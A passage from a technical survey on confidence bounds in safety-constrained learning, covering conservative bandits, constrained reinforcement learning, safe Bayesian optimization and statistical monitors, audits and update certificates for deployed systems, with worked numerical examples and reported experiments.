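*Conservative Bandits* (2016) added a safety rule to bandit problems, in which a learner chooses one action at a time and sees only that action's reward. At every step, the learner's total expected reward so far must be at least a set fraction, such as 95%, of what the baseline would have earned. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the rule to actions described by features, such as a customer's age and the type of advertisement. Its algorithm, CLUCB, finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound and takes it only if the total would still satisfy the rule when the true rewards are as low as the data plausibly allow. Otherwise, it uses the baseline.

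Suppose the baseline's expected reward is known to be 0.50 and the learner must keep 95% of it, an average of 0.475. Each baseline step adds 0.025 to the learner's surplus. An untried action might yield no reward, so trying it once could reduce the surplus by 0.475. The learner therefore has to use the baseline 19 times before its first experiment.

Now suppose the new action's average reward is 0.60. After n trials, the learner subtracts an allowance for luck from the total reward of those trials, and again assumes that the next trial could earn nothing. The table shows how many baseline steps the learner needs before it can use the new action permanently, with δ = 0.05.

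| Bound on the new action's total reward | Baseline steps needed | Reward forgone |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (expected reward of past trials known exactly) | 19 | 2 |
| Mixture bound, tuned for 100 trials | 197 | 20 |
| Union bound, share δ/(n(n+1)) for trial n | 521 | 52 |

The learner needs the largest surplus around the 15th trial of the new action with the mixture, and around the 138th with the union bound. After that, the new action's rewards grow faster than the deduction and the learner can stop using the baseline. Kazerouni and colleagues prove a similar result for CLUCB, whose number of baseline steps has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the run. A wide bound therefore causes a one-time loss in this setting.

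The rule limits the total loss but not the loss on any single step, so a learner with a large surplus may lose it on one action that turns out to be terrible. This is acceptable for an advertiser but not for a robot that could break.

A manager may also check the total only every few days. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner fall below the required total between checkpoints if it could still recover by using the baseline until the next one. In the example, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the learner could count on up to 25 units of future surplus from the start. Even with the union bound, it would never have to use the baseline if the new action kept averaging 0.60. Checking less often can therefore help more than tightening the bound, but the operator has to tolerate a shortfall between checkpoints.

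### Union bounds in constrained reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects which state the system reaches next. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) gives the example of a Mars rover for which the effect of each movement on its position is known, but the hazard at each place is not. Each state-action pair has an unknown expected reward and one or more unknown expected costs. The rover has to collect as much reward as possible while keeping each average cost within a limit.

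The C-UCRL algorithm adds a margin to every estimate, which makes its reward estimates optimistic and its cost estimates pessimistic. It then finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic costs are within the limits. In each episode, it runs a safe baseline policy for a fixed number of steps to gather data on every state and action, and then runs the new policy. The new policy runs for a larger share of each successive episode, so after 100 episodes the baseline has taken only 2% of all steps.

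The margin for an action that the learner has taken N times in a given state is

√( ln( SA(m+1)π²t³/(3δ) ) / (2N) ),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, m the number of costs and t the step at which the current episode began. The expression inside the logarithm comes from four union bounds. Hoeffding's inequality gives the error probability for one estimate based on a fixed number of visits. Since the number of visits depends on earlier results, Zheng and Ratliff add up the error over every possible number from 1 to t. They then add it up over the SA pairs of state and action, over the reward and the m costs, and over every step at which an episode could begin. The start at step t gets a share of 6δ/(π²t²), as in one of the schedules described earlier.

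The next table shows the effect of each correction separately for a problem with 100 state-action pairs and one cost, after 10,000 steps and 400 visits to one pair, with δ = 0.05. The middle column drops the union over start times and gives visit number n a share of δ proportional to 1/n². The last column uses the normal mixture in the form that Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020) adopted for the learner UCRL3 in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*.

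| Contribution to the logarithm | C-UCRL | Union over visits only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error allowance (two-sided) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 pairs of state and action | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| One reward and one cost | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Number of visits | 9.2 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| Start of the episode | 18.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 37.1 | 21.5 | 11.3 |
| Margin | 0.215 | 0.164 | 0.119 |

A bound that holds at all times removes the unions over visits and start times, and reduces the margin by 45%. However, slightly more than half of that reduction is available without a martingale, because the union over start times is redundant. An estimate changes only when the learner visits the pair again, so a bound that covers every number of visits already covers every episode.

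The union bounds over states, actions and costs are still needed, because each combination has its own unknown value. They contribute 5.3 to the mixture's total of 11.3, more than twice as much as the repeated looks. The same was true of UBEV, the reinforcement-learning algorithm with an iterated-logarithm bound.

These margins affect how much reward the learner can collect. Suppose the average cost must stay below 0.40, and the learner can alternate between a profitable action with an estimated cost of 0.50 and an idle one with zero cost. With C-UCRL's margin, the learner must treat the profitable action's cost as 0.715, so it can take that action 56% of the time. The mixture allows 65%, and a learner that knew the cost was exactly 0.50 could take it 80% of the time.

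As in UCRL2, the margin widens while the learner is not visiting a state-action pair. If the pair stayed at 400 visits, C-UCRL's margin would increase from 0.215 at step 10,000 to 0.252 at step 1,000,000, making the action look more dangerous without any new evidence. C-UCRL avoids most of this widening by returning to the baseline in every episode.

Zheng and Ratliff prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy C-UCRL uses has a long-run average cost within the limits. An individual step can still have a high cost. The proof applies when the effect of each action on the state is known and the learner can always find a policy that meets the pessimistic limits. In a small test with two actions, the best permitted policy took the riskier action 75% of the time, and C-UCRL never took it more often than that on average. Zheng and Ratliff did not compare their union bounds with a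 time-uniform bound.

### One bound for every action

A learner can avoid a separate correction for each action if it estimates all their rewards with one shared model. In the linear model that CLUCB uses, each action has a known feature vector φ, and its expected reward is the inner product of φ and an unknown weight vector θ. A bound on the error in the estimate of θ therefore also bounds the error in every action's estimated reward, including actions the learner has never tried.

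Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published the standard bound of this kind in 2011, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. Let V be ρI plus the sum of φφᵀ over all past steps, where I is the identity matrix and ρ a positive number chosen in advance. V records how much data the learner has in each direction of the feature space. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted reward is at most

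( σ√( ln det(V/ρ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ) + √ρ B ) × √( φᵀV⁻¹φ )

for all actions and at all times, where σ limits the noise in the rewards and B is an upper limit on the length of θ. The last factor is large for actions unlike those the learner has tried.

The proof uses the mixture method in several dimensions. A bet now has a direction as well as a size, and the gambler divides the initial stake among bets in all directions according to a normal distribution. As long as the combined wealth stays below 1/δ, the errors in all directions are bounded at once. The bound is called self-normalized because it measures the accumulated noise relative to the data that produced it. With a single feature that always equals 1, the bound reduces to the earlier mixture formula.

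The log-determinant term, ln det(V/ρ), widens the bound so that it holds in every direction at every time. The term is larger when the learner has explored more directions. The table gives its value after 10,000 steps with ten features, assuming that ρ = 1 and that each action has length 1 and points along a single direction. The last column gives the resulting square root for δ = 0.05.

| Distribution of the 10,000 steps | Log-determinant | Multiplier of σ |
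|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 9,910 in one direction, 10 in each of the others | 30.8 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 in each direction | 69.1 | 8.7 |

Srinivas and colleagues introduced GP-UCB in 2010, applying the same idea of optimism to functions modelled by a Gaussian process. For a finite set of actions, one of their original analyses used a union bound over actions and steps, with the same formula that Wachi and colleagues later used for pairs of targets. At step 10,000, this gives a multiplier of 7.6 with 1,000 actions and 8.5 with a million. The union bound is therefore slightly tighter than the self-normalized bound if the data is spread evenly, and looser if it is concentrated.

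The two bounds make different assumptions. The union bound treats the unknown function as a random draw from the Gaussian process, so the bound's failure probability is partly a probability over functions. The self-normalized bound applies to one fixed function, which requires the extra term √ρ B. It also covers infinitely many actions directly, whereas the union bound needs a finite grid and an allowance for the gaps between grid points.

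The self-normalized bound extends to Gaussian processes, which can have infinitely many features. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) describe how the versions for fixed functions developed. Srinivas and colleagues' version required bounded noise and had larger constants. Chowdhury and Gopalan's 2017 version is now the most common in safety analyses. It replaces the log-determinant of the actual data with a limit based on the largest value any data set of that size could produce. In the example with concentrated data, this raises the multiplier from 6.1 to 8.8. A cautious learner is likely to have concentrated data, so using the actual determinant helps it most. Fiedler and colleagues point out that Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis already contained a bound that uses the actual determinant, but few people in machine learning have used it.

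### Does a tighter bound earn more reward?

Several experiments come close to answering this question, but none described here replaces a per-step union bound with a confidence sequence in a safety-constrained learner while keeping everything else the same.

Garcelon and colleagues suspected that conservative algorithms lose reward mainly because their bounds are loose. They tested this by simulating a version that knew the exact expected reward of its past actions. Its regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action, was almost as low as that of a learner with no safety rule. The rule itself added very little regret, so a tighter bound could reduce regret a lot.

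Their algorithm, CLUCB2, changes CLUCB in two ways. It bounds the total of past rewards directly with a martingale inequality, and when the most promising action is unsafe, it takes the most promising safe action instead of falling back on the baseline. They tested these changes separately in a version without features, where each problem had ten actions with rewards of 0 or 1. The permitted shortfall was 5%, δ was 0.01, and each run lasted a million steps. They generated 70 problems, ran 40 simulations of each, and reported results for the problem on which the new algorithm had the smallest advantage.

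| Version | Regret compared with the original |
|---|---|
| New bound only | 43% lower |
| New choice of action only | 12% lower |
| Both | more than 51% lower |

This is good evidence that a tighter bound can earn a constrained learner much more reward, particularly since Garcelon and colleagues chose the least favourable problem. But it isn't evidence that time-uniform bounds are better than union bounds. CLUCB's bound already holds at all times, and the new bound contains the logarithm of 3n²/δ, where n is the number of steps away from the baseline. A union bound over steps would produce a squared count of this kind. The new bound is tighter because it covers only one number, the total reward so far, whereas CLUCB's covers every direction of the feature space.

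The size of this effect depends on the number of features. In one of Garcelon and colleagues' experiments, there were 100 features, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ was again 0.01. After 1,000 steps, CLUCB could deduct as much as 133 from the total reward, if θ has a length of at most 1. CLUCB2 deducts 33. A mixture bound on the same total, tuned for 1,000 steps, would deduct only 11, so making CLUCB2's bound time-uniform might improve it further, though they did not try this.

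In that experiment, the new choice of action accounted for nearly all of a 38% reduction in regret on the least favourable problem. Averaged over all the problems, the pattern was similar to that of the version without features. Another experiment used ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people to simulate a system learning a new user's taste. With a permitted shortfall of 1%, CLUCB2 had less than half of CLUCB's regret, but this test combined both changes, so it doesn't separate their effects.

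*Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2023) compares two new algorithms with OFUL, which uses the self-normalized bound from 2011. All three take the action with the highest upper confidence bound and differ only in how they compute that bound. Like OFUL's, the new bounds come from a mixture, but they combine the evidence from the data with the limit on the length of θ more efficiently. The simpler version, AMM-UCB, puts the two parts of the multiplier under one square root instead of adding them, which makes the bound 29% narrower if the parts are equal. CMM-UCB solves an optimization problem to get the tightest bound that the same information allows.

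The task was to choose settings for a classifier over 500 rounds, with the classifier's accuracy as the reward. The table gives the average accuracy over all rounds and 100 repetitions.

| Data set | OFUL | AMM-UCB | CMM-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raisin | 0.764 | 0.800 | 0.818 |
| Maternal | 0.722 | 0.736 | 0.744 |
| Banknotes | 0.929 | 0.948 | 0.954 |

The tighter the bound, the higher the average reward on all three data sets. The best accuracy found during a run was nearly the same for all three algorithms, so the tighter bounds mainly reduced the number of rounds spent on poor settings. Since all three bounds hold at all times, the experiment measures the benefit of a better confidence sequence, not the improvement over a union bound. The experiment also had no safety constraint. A constraint would probably make the bound matter more, because the learner would need it to decide which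 actions are allowed as well as which to prefer.

UCRL3 replaces union bounds with time-uniform bounds. Bourel and colleagues designed it because UCRL2, on which C-UCRL is also based, takes a long time to start learning even in small problems. They attribute part of this delay to the loose union bounds UCRL2 uses to handle the random number of visits. If the 100 pairs in the earlier example come from 20 states and five actions, the margin for a reward after 400 visits is 0.391 with UCRL2 and 0.136 with UCRL3's mixture bound.

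Most of this difference comes from UCRL2's loose constants. A carefully calculated union bound over visits, with the same error allowance as UCRL3's mixture, would give a margin of 0.176. The time-uniform bound therefore accounts for only the reduction from 0.176 to 0.136.

Bourel and colleagues tested UCRL3 on a simulated river with 6 or 25 states, two grid worlds with 20 and 55 states, and a random problem with 100 states. UCRL3 had clearly lower regret than UCRL2 and two later UCRL2 variants in every test, and its unproductive initial phase was about a tenth as long as UCRL2's. However, they had also changed how the algorithm bounds the probability of reaching each state and made its planner ignore unlikely next states unless those states could affect the result. They report that the tighter bounds and the new planner were both essential. The experiments had no safety constraint, so they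 do not show how much reward a constrained learner such as C-UCRL would gain from the same changes.

### Safe Bayesian optimization

In some systems, a surplus from earlier steps cannot make up for a bad one. An engineer tuning a robot's controller may want to avoid every setting that could make the robot crash, and a doctor adjusting a brain stimulator may want to avoid any that would hurt the patient. Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting by fitting a Gaussian process to the results so far. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, also requires every setting it tries to perform above a given threshold.

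SafeOpt starts from settings known to be safe and expands outwards. It needs a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly performance can change between nearby settings. Suppose the safety threshold is 0, performance changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and a tested setting has an estimated performance of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the lower bound is two standard deviations below the estimate, it equals 0.8, and every setting within a distance of 0.4 is safe. Placing the bound six standard deviations below the estimate halves this distance to 0.2. At ten standard deviations, the lower bound is 0, and the algorithm cannot expand from this setting.

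Valid bounds are often this wide. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they know of instead uses a fixed multiplier, usually 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations. The safety proof does not apply to these implementations.

To test whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. On average, with a multiplier of 2, the true function left the uncertainty band at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the heuristic worked well for some functions and very badly for others. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function with the same multiplier, and it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With only one function tested, 29% is not a typical failure rate, but it shows that the heuristic can fail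 often even when the model is otherwise correct.

A confidence sequence alone would not solve this problem. For a fixed function, the valid multiplier is the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is, plus a statistical term that contains δ and the log-determinant. The norm plays the same role as the length of θ in the linear model. In the simulations of the uncertainty band, the norm was 10, so the valid multiplier was above 10 before any allowance for noise or repeated looks.

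The norm of a real robot's performance function is unknown and difficult to bound from engineering knowledge. A bound that is too low invalidates the guarantee, while one that is too high may prevent any exploration. The assumed norm can also affect the multiplier much more than how the error allowance is divided. Raising the norm from 10 to 20 adds 10 to the multiplier, whereas cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds only 0.7 when the log-determinant is 30.8 and the noise is scaled as in the earlier linear example.

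Fiedler and colleagues propose two remedies. Real-β-SafeOpt replaces the fixed multiplier with a valid modern bound that uses the actual data, which restores the guarantee if the engineer knows a limit on the norm. LoSBO relies on the Lipschitz constant for safety instead of the norm. In their experiments, LoSBO was safe and performed better than the existing method on several classes of functions. They also developed a version for problems with more settings to tune, where SafeOpt's grid of possible settings becomes too large.

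The Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret than the norm because it bounds how much performance can change when an engineer changes a setting by a given amount. But the engineer still has to know the constant in advance, since estimating it from experiments would require trying settings before knowing whether they are safe.

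## Monitoring a deployed system for violations

The operator has to keep monitoring a system after release, because a system that passed every test can still break its limits in use if an assumed constant was wrong or its surroundings have changed. In the simplest case, each observation is one decision that complies with a rule or violates it. In most of this section, α is the total error probability allowed across all looks at one stream of decisions for as long as the system is in use.

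### Alarms and compliance certificates

An operator may want to know when the violation rate rises above a permitted limit, or may want to show that it is below the limit. These tasks need opposite null hypotheses.

The null hypothesis of an alarm test is that the rate is within the limit, and the alarm goes off when there is enough evidence that the rate is too high. A false alarm may shut down a system that was working properly. α limits the probability of a false alarm, but not how long a system above the limit keeps running before the alarm goes off.

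A certificate test assumes that the rate is at or above the limit and certifies the system only if there is enough evidence that the rate is lower. The level α bounds the probability of certifying a system that breaks the limit, but not how long it takes to certify a compliant one. Until the system is certified, the operator may keep restrictions that reduce reward, such as human approval of each decision.

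The absence of an alarm therefore does not certify that the violation rate is within the limit. An alarm test would not raise an alarm after 100 decisions without a violation, but a system with a violation rate of 2% would have a 13% chance of the same record. The operator can run an alarm test and a certification test on the same data. Each can use the full α, because the rate is either within the limit or above it, so only one of the tests can be in error.

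### How long each one takes

Suppose the limit is 1%, the true rate is 3% and α is 0.05. If the operator bets that the rate is 3%, each violation multiplies the wealth by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and every other decision multiplies it by 0.97/0.99 = 0.98. The game is fair or unfavourable if the true rate is 1% or less. At 3%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.03 ln 3 + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132

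per decision. This is the information per observation, and no other bet grows faster. The wealth has to reach 20, so the delay is about ln(20)/0.0132, or 230 decisions.

The operator would need to know the true rate to place this bet, but a mixture of bets avoids the problem. If the operator divides the initial stake equally among bets on rates of 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, none matches the true rate, but the bets on 2% and 4% grow nearly as fast as the ideal one. The alarm then sounds after about 325 decisions. Spreading the stake evenly over all rates from 0 to 100% increases this to about 530, because most of the stake goes on rates that are far too high.

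The table compares these with union bounds, which use a version of Hoeffding's inequality suited to rare events. The last column is for certifying a system with a true rate of 0.3%, where the four bets are on 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and 0.0625%.

| Method | Decisions until alarm | Violations by then | Decisions until certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal bet, true rate known | 230 | 7 | 880 |
| Mixture of four bets | 325 | 10 | 1,080 |
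| Mixture over all rates | 530 | 16 | 2,610 |
| Union bound, 10,000 planned looks | 930 | 28 | 3,580 |
| Union bound, a look after every decision, no limit | 1,320 | 40 | 5,970 |

The system commits about 30 more violations before the alarm with an open-ended union bound than with the four-bet mixture. The compliant system also stays under restrictions for nearly 4,900 more decisions with the union bound. If the restrictions reduce reward by 0.1 per decision, the total reward lost while waiting for the certificate is 108 with the mixture and 597 with the union bound.

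These figures assume that violations arrive at an even pace. In practice, an alarm may take only a handful of violations, which can come close together or far apart, so the delay varies widely. With the ideal bet, its standard deviation is about 220 decisions, almost as large as the delay itself. Using a bound suited to rare events matters even more than avoiding the union bound. With the ordinary Hoeffding inequality, the alarm would take about 3,700 decisions, even with a single planned look.

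### Comparing a system with its earlier performance

An operator can test whether a system has become worse since release instead of checking it against a fixed limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a monitor for models whose predictions can eventually be checked against the correct answers. Before release, the monitor calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate from a labelled test set. After release, it maintains a confidence sequence for the current error rate. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current rate exceeds the earlier upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. Each bound gets half of the allowed false-alarm probability, which covers the monitor's whole lifetime.

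The tolerance allows the monitor to ignore harmless changes. A hospital sees more flu patients in winter, for example, but a diagnostic model may perform just as well then. An alarm at every change in the data would cause needless retraining.

The size of the pre-release test set limits what this monitor can detect, however long it runs. With 1,000 labelled examples and a 0.025 probability of error allotted to the bound, Hoeffding's upper bound is 4.3 percentage points above the measured error rate. If the tolerance is 5 points, the monitor can reliably detect only increases of more than about 9 points. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to 1.4 points. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance, which reduce this margin when errors are rare.

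If the error rate drifts, the monitor can use an empirical-Bernstein mixture to bound the average rate since release.

### Changes that begin late

A monitor that combines all the data since release reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose the violation rate is 0.5% for the first 10,000 decisions and then jumps to 3%. If a gambler bets on 3% from the start, their wealth falls to about 10⁻⁶⁴ before the jump and takes another 11,500 decisions to reach 20. The mixture over all rates still needs about 5,300, because the average violation rate since release doesn't reach 1% until 2,500 decisions after the jump.

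The remedy is to let a new gambler start at every decision, so that the one who starts when the trouble begins has no earlier losses to recover. To keep the lifetime probability of a false alarm at 5%, the gamblers have to share one initial unit. If gambler j gets a share of 1/(j(j+1)), the gambler who starts after 10,000 decisions has to multiply their share by about 2 billion to raise an alarm, which takes 1,630 decisions. The unit has to be split because the start of the trouble is unknown, and splitting it delays detection, as dividing the error probability does in a union bound.

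Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, avoid this cost by giving a weaker guarantee. Every gambler starts with a full unit, so after t decisions the gamblers have brought t units in total. If the system is compliant, their expected total wealth at any stopping time τ is at most the expected value of τ. An alarm that sounds when the total reaches 10,000 therefore satisfies

10,000 ≤ expected wealth at the alarm ≤ expected number of decisions before the alarm.

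The average run length, or average time to a false alarm, is at least 10,000 decisions. The monitor only has to track the gamblers' total wealth. After each decision, it adds 1 to the previous total and multiplies the result by that decision's betting factor. Alternatively, it can track only the richest gambler, resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. These two rules extend the classical Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM methods, which used likelihood ratios between known distributions.

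| Monitor | False-alarm guarantee | Delay, trouble from the start | Delay, trouble after 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet on 3% | 5% over the lifetime | 230 | 11,500 |
| Mixture over all rates | 5% over the lifetime | 530 | 5,300 |
| New gambler at each decision, shared stake | 5% over the lifetime | 280 | 1,630 |
| E-detector, richest gambler only | One per 10,000 decisions on average | 700 | 700 |

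The e-detector detects violations more slowly at first, but it does not get slower as the system keeps running. An operator who wants this property must accept repeated false alarms. For a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, the guarantee allows one false alarm every ten days on average. That is reasonable if an alarm sends a few cases to a human reviewer, but not if it shuts down a factory. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which methods that limit the probability of a false alarm often take longer to detect a change.

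Shin and colleagues need to know what counts as normal, but not the full distribution of the data. In one example, they follow the point differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They assume the differences never exceed 80 points, treat an average of −1 or below as normal, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games. The detector raised its alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

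*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes another method, which works when the normal level isn't known in advance. It builds one confidence sequence forwards from the start of the data and another backwards from the latest observation, and reports a change when the two no longer overlap. It detects larger changes sooner.

### Stopping a robot when its safety proof fails

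Some systems come with a mathematical argument for their safety that a monitor can check while the system runs. A barrier certificate is a nonnegative function B of a robot's state that is at least 1 wherever the robot is unsafe and whose expected value never increases from one step to the next. B is therefore a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality a robot that starts where B is 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe. But if B is a neural network trained on simulations, its expected value may rise in the real world.

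In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) bet against the claim that B does not tend to rise. This is an alarm test, despite the word "certificate", because its null hypothesis is that the certificate is valid. Each step multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ × (change in B). The monitor sets λ from past changes in B, giving recent ones more weight, and bets nothing when B has recently been falling. It therefore loses no wealth in those periods, which reduces the problem of late changes.

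With valid certificates and an allowance of 5% per episode, the new monitor raised an alarm in at most 0.9% of runs from any of 1,000 starting states. A simpler monitor that tracks the ratio of B to its starting value raised one in up to 4.8% of runs. When the certificate was invalid from the start, the new monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% for 79% of the starting states, compared with 24% for the simpler one.

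They then tested a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In 180 runs, they introduced faults such as rotating every movement command by 90° or pushing the arm with a constant force. When the monitor raised an alarm, it stopped the arm.

| Threshold for the alarm | Runs that became unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 46.1% | 6.7% |
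| Constant threshold | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Lower threshold early in the run | 10.6% | 5.6% |

Stopping the arm prevented most unsafe runs. Some were still unsafe because the arm left its permitted area within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. Stopping prevented the completion of only two tasks, partly because the faults had already made most tasks impossible and the monitor raised no alarms in runs without faults. The lower early threshold also weakens the guarantee, raising the limit on the false-alarm probability from the nominal α of 10% to 27% per run.

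A system can be safe even when its certificate is invalid. In one simulated system, 47% of runs raised an alarm after a disturbance, yet none became unsafe, even without a stop. The alarms were correct, because the certificate was invalid, but stopping the system would have reduced reward without improving safety.

These guarantees cover each episode separately. The union bound that Cao and colleagues suggest would raise the alarm threshold from 10 to 10,000 to cover 1,000 episodes with a single 10% allowance. Every episode would then need four times as much evidence, measured on a log scale, to trigger an alarm. That would leave even less chance of stopping in time when a fault takes effect within 35 steps.

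### Searching for the worst failures

A system can have a low average violation rate and still fail often in one group of cases. An auditor can look for such a group by choosing each test case in light of earlier results, but the test cases then no longer represent ordinary use. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows such choices by testing a single hypothesis about every group. For the alarm, the null hypothesis is that the system meets a required accuracy in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases. The auditor can bet against any group at any time, and no betting strategy has a positive expected gain if the null hypothesis is true.

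To pass the system, the auditor must reject a different null hypothesis, which is that they will find a failing group within a set budget of test cases and test only such groups from then on. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before the auditor has used up the budget, because a failing group might still turn up. The auditor can therefore raise an alarm early but has to use the whole budget before passing the system.

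They applied the method to a language-model program that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. If the required accuracy were 83%, a test of the average should not reject the system. An auditor who knew the worst category and its accuracy could typically reject it after about 17 cases. In their simulations, auditors with perfect knowledge of a planted failure needed 15 to 25 cases.

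Real auditors have to find the failing group first. The most powerful of their adaptive tests places new bets throughout the audit, like the gamblers who start at every decision, so early misses matter less. Auditors with weaker search strategies often passed systems that had planted failures. The statistical guarantee still held, because those systems had passed those particular audits. A pass shows robustness only if the auditor's search would have found a failure.

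### Certifying that an update changed only what it should

The EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration both allow for product changes that the developer declared in advance. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to show that an update to a language model stayed within its declared scope. Before training, the developer commits to a description of the inputs on which the model's decisions may change. Afterwards, the old and new models process the same traffic, and every changed decision outside that scope counts as leakage. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the test only compares the two models' decisions.

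The null hypothesis of this certificate test is that the leakage rate exceeds a tolerance. The table shows how many samples a perfectly contained update needs to pass at a tolerance of 2% with α = 0.05. The union-bound figures are calculated for comparison.

| Method | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Theoretical lower bound | 149 |
| Mixture with half its stake on zero leakage | 172 |
| Mixture over all rates | 451 |
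| Union bound, 10,000 planned looks | 605 |
| Union bound, a look after every sample, no limit | 811 |

The mixture over all rates needs three times the minimum number of samples, but its upper bound on leakage can support any tolerance. The version with 172 samples works only for a tolerance fixed in advance. In a simulation with leakage of exactly 2%, recalculating an ordinary 95% bound after every five samples gave a false certificate in 33% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the mixture over all rates and 3.3% for the fixed-tolerance version.

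Usama and Qadir compared four candidates for each update and could choose the best one, so they gave each candidate α/4. For a contained update, this raises the number of samples from 451 to about 530.

In the experiments, certification was usually difficult because of the updates themselves. A standard medical update to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model changed 9.9% of decisions outside medicine, and no standard update of this kind qualified for even a 5% certificate. Training the new models to also reproduce the old models' decisions on other prompts allowed the medical, legal and policy updates to Qwen and Llama to qualify for that certificate after 200 to 1,750 samples. The extra training reduced the medical improvement on Qwen.

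The update does not cause all leakage. Running the unchanged Qwen model with different batches of inputs altered 0.7% of its multiple-choice decisions, so no tester could certify a rate below that. In open-ended conversation, the same change altered the substance of 11% to 21% of responses, and no update received a certificate. A certificate also does not show whether the permitted changes are good, and it applies only to the kind of traffic the tester sampled. If some out-of-scope inputs later become three times as common, the limit on leakage can triple.

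### An alarm that went off on clean data

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, describe a monitor that failed even though its mathematics was correct. They ran three large pretrained forecasting models on five data sets, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. The models stayed fixed, but a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates from new errors, adjusted their forecasts after every step. The monitor controlled when the filter adapted more quickly.

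The monitor ranked each of the filter's errors against the previous 250. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, then so is every rank, and a bet on unusually large errors is fair. The monitor combined 19 such bets and raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20. It then reset the wealth and increased the filter's adaptation rate.

Han and Qu ran three versions of the monitor on data with no added faults. If the errors had been exchangeable, Ville's inequality would have limited the expected number of runs with an alarm to about 7 of 135. All 135 runs had at least one alarm, and most had dozens or hundreds. Half of the first alarms came within 460 steps, in tests of 12,922 to 52,117 steps.

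To find the cause, the researchers gave the same monitor independent random scores, and it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. They then ran the whole system on artificial data with independent noise and no drift, and the monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs. The betting procedure alone therefore did not explain the failure. The filter's errors were not exchangeable, partly because the filter kept changing and perhaps because of how it received its data. Each forecast covered 96 steps, and consecutive forecasts shared 95, so an unusual value affected many errors in a row. The experiment did not separate these causes.

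The earlier example with a 1% limit shows how dependence can do this. Three violations in a row multiply the wealth by 27, enough to raise an alarm from a starting wealth of 1. If violations are independent and occur 1% of the time, the chance that three given decisions are all violations is one in a million. But if a single software fault typically causes ten violations in a row, such runs are common even when the long-run rate is below 1%. After the first violation in such a run, the chance that the next decision is also a violation, given the past, is far above the limit, so the bet favours the gambler.

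The alarms were strictly correct, because the forecast errors were not exchangeable. But they were of little use to the operator, who needed to know whether the forecasts had become worse and whether faster adaptation would help. A monitor like Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests only for a harmful increase in error, which is more useful to know about, but it also assumes independent data. Valentin's online check of forecast uncertainty likewise ignores small deviations and harmless caution, and it assumes that dependence over time is usually weak enough not to matter. Han and Qu's results show that this assumption needs checking in each deployment.

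An e-detector would not have helped either. Han and Qu applied two kinds of e-detector to the same streams, and both raised alarms in every run, even with a threshold of 100,000. At a threshold of 10,000, one of them raised a median of 320 alarms per run, compared with the one to five or so that exchangeable data would have produced.

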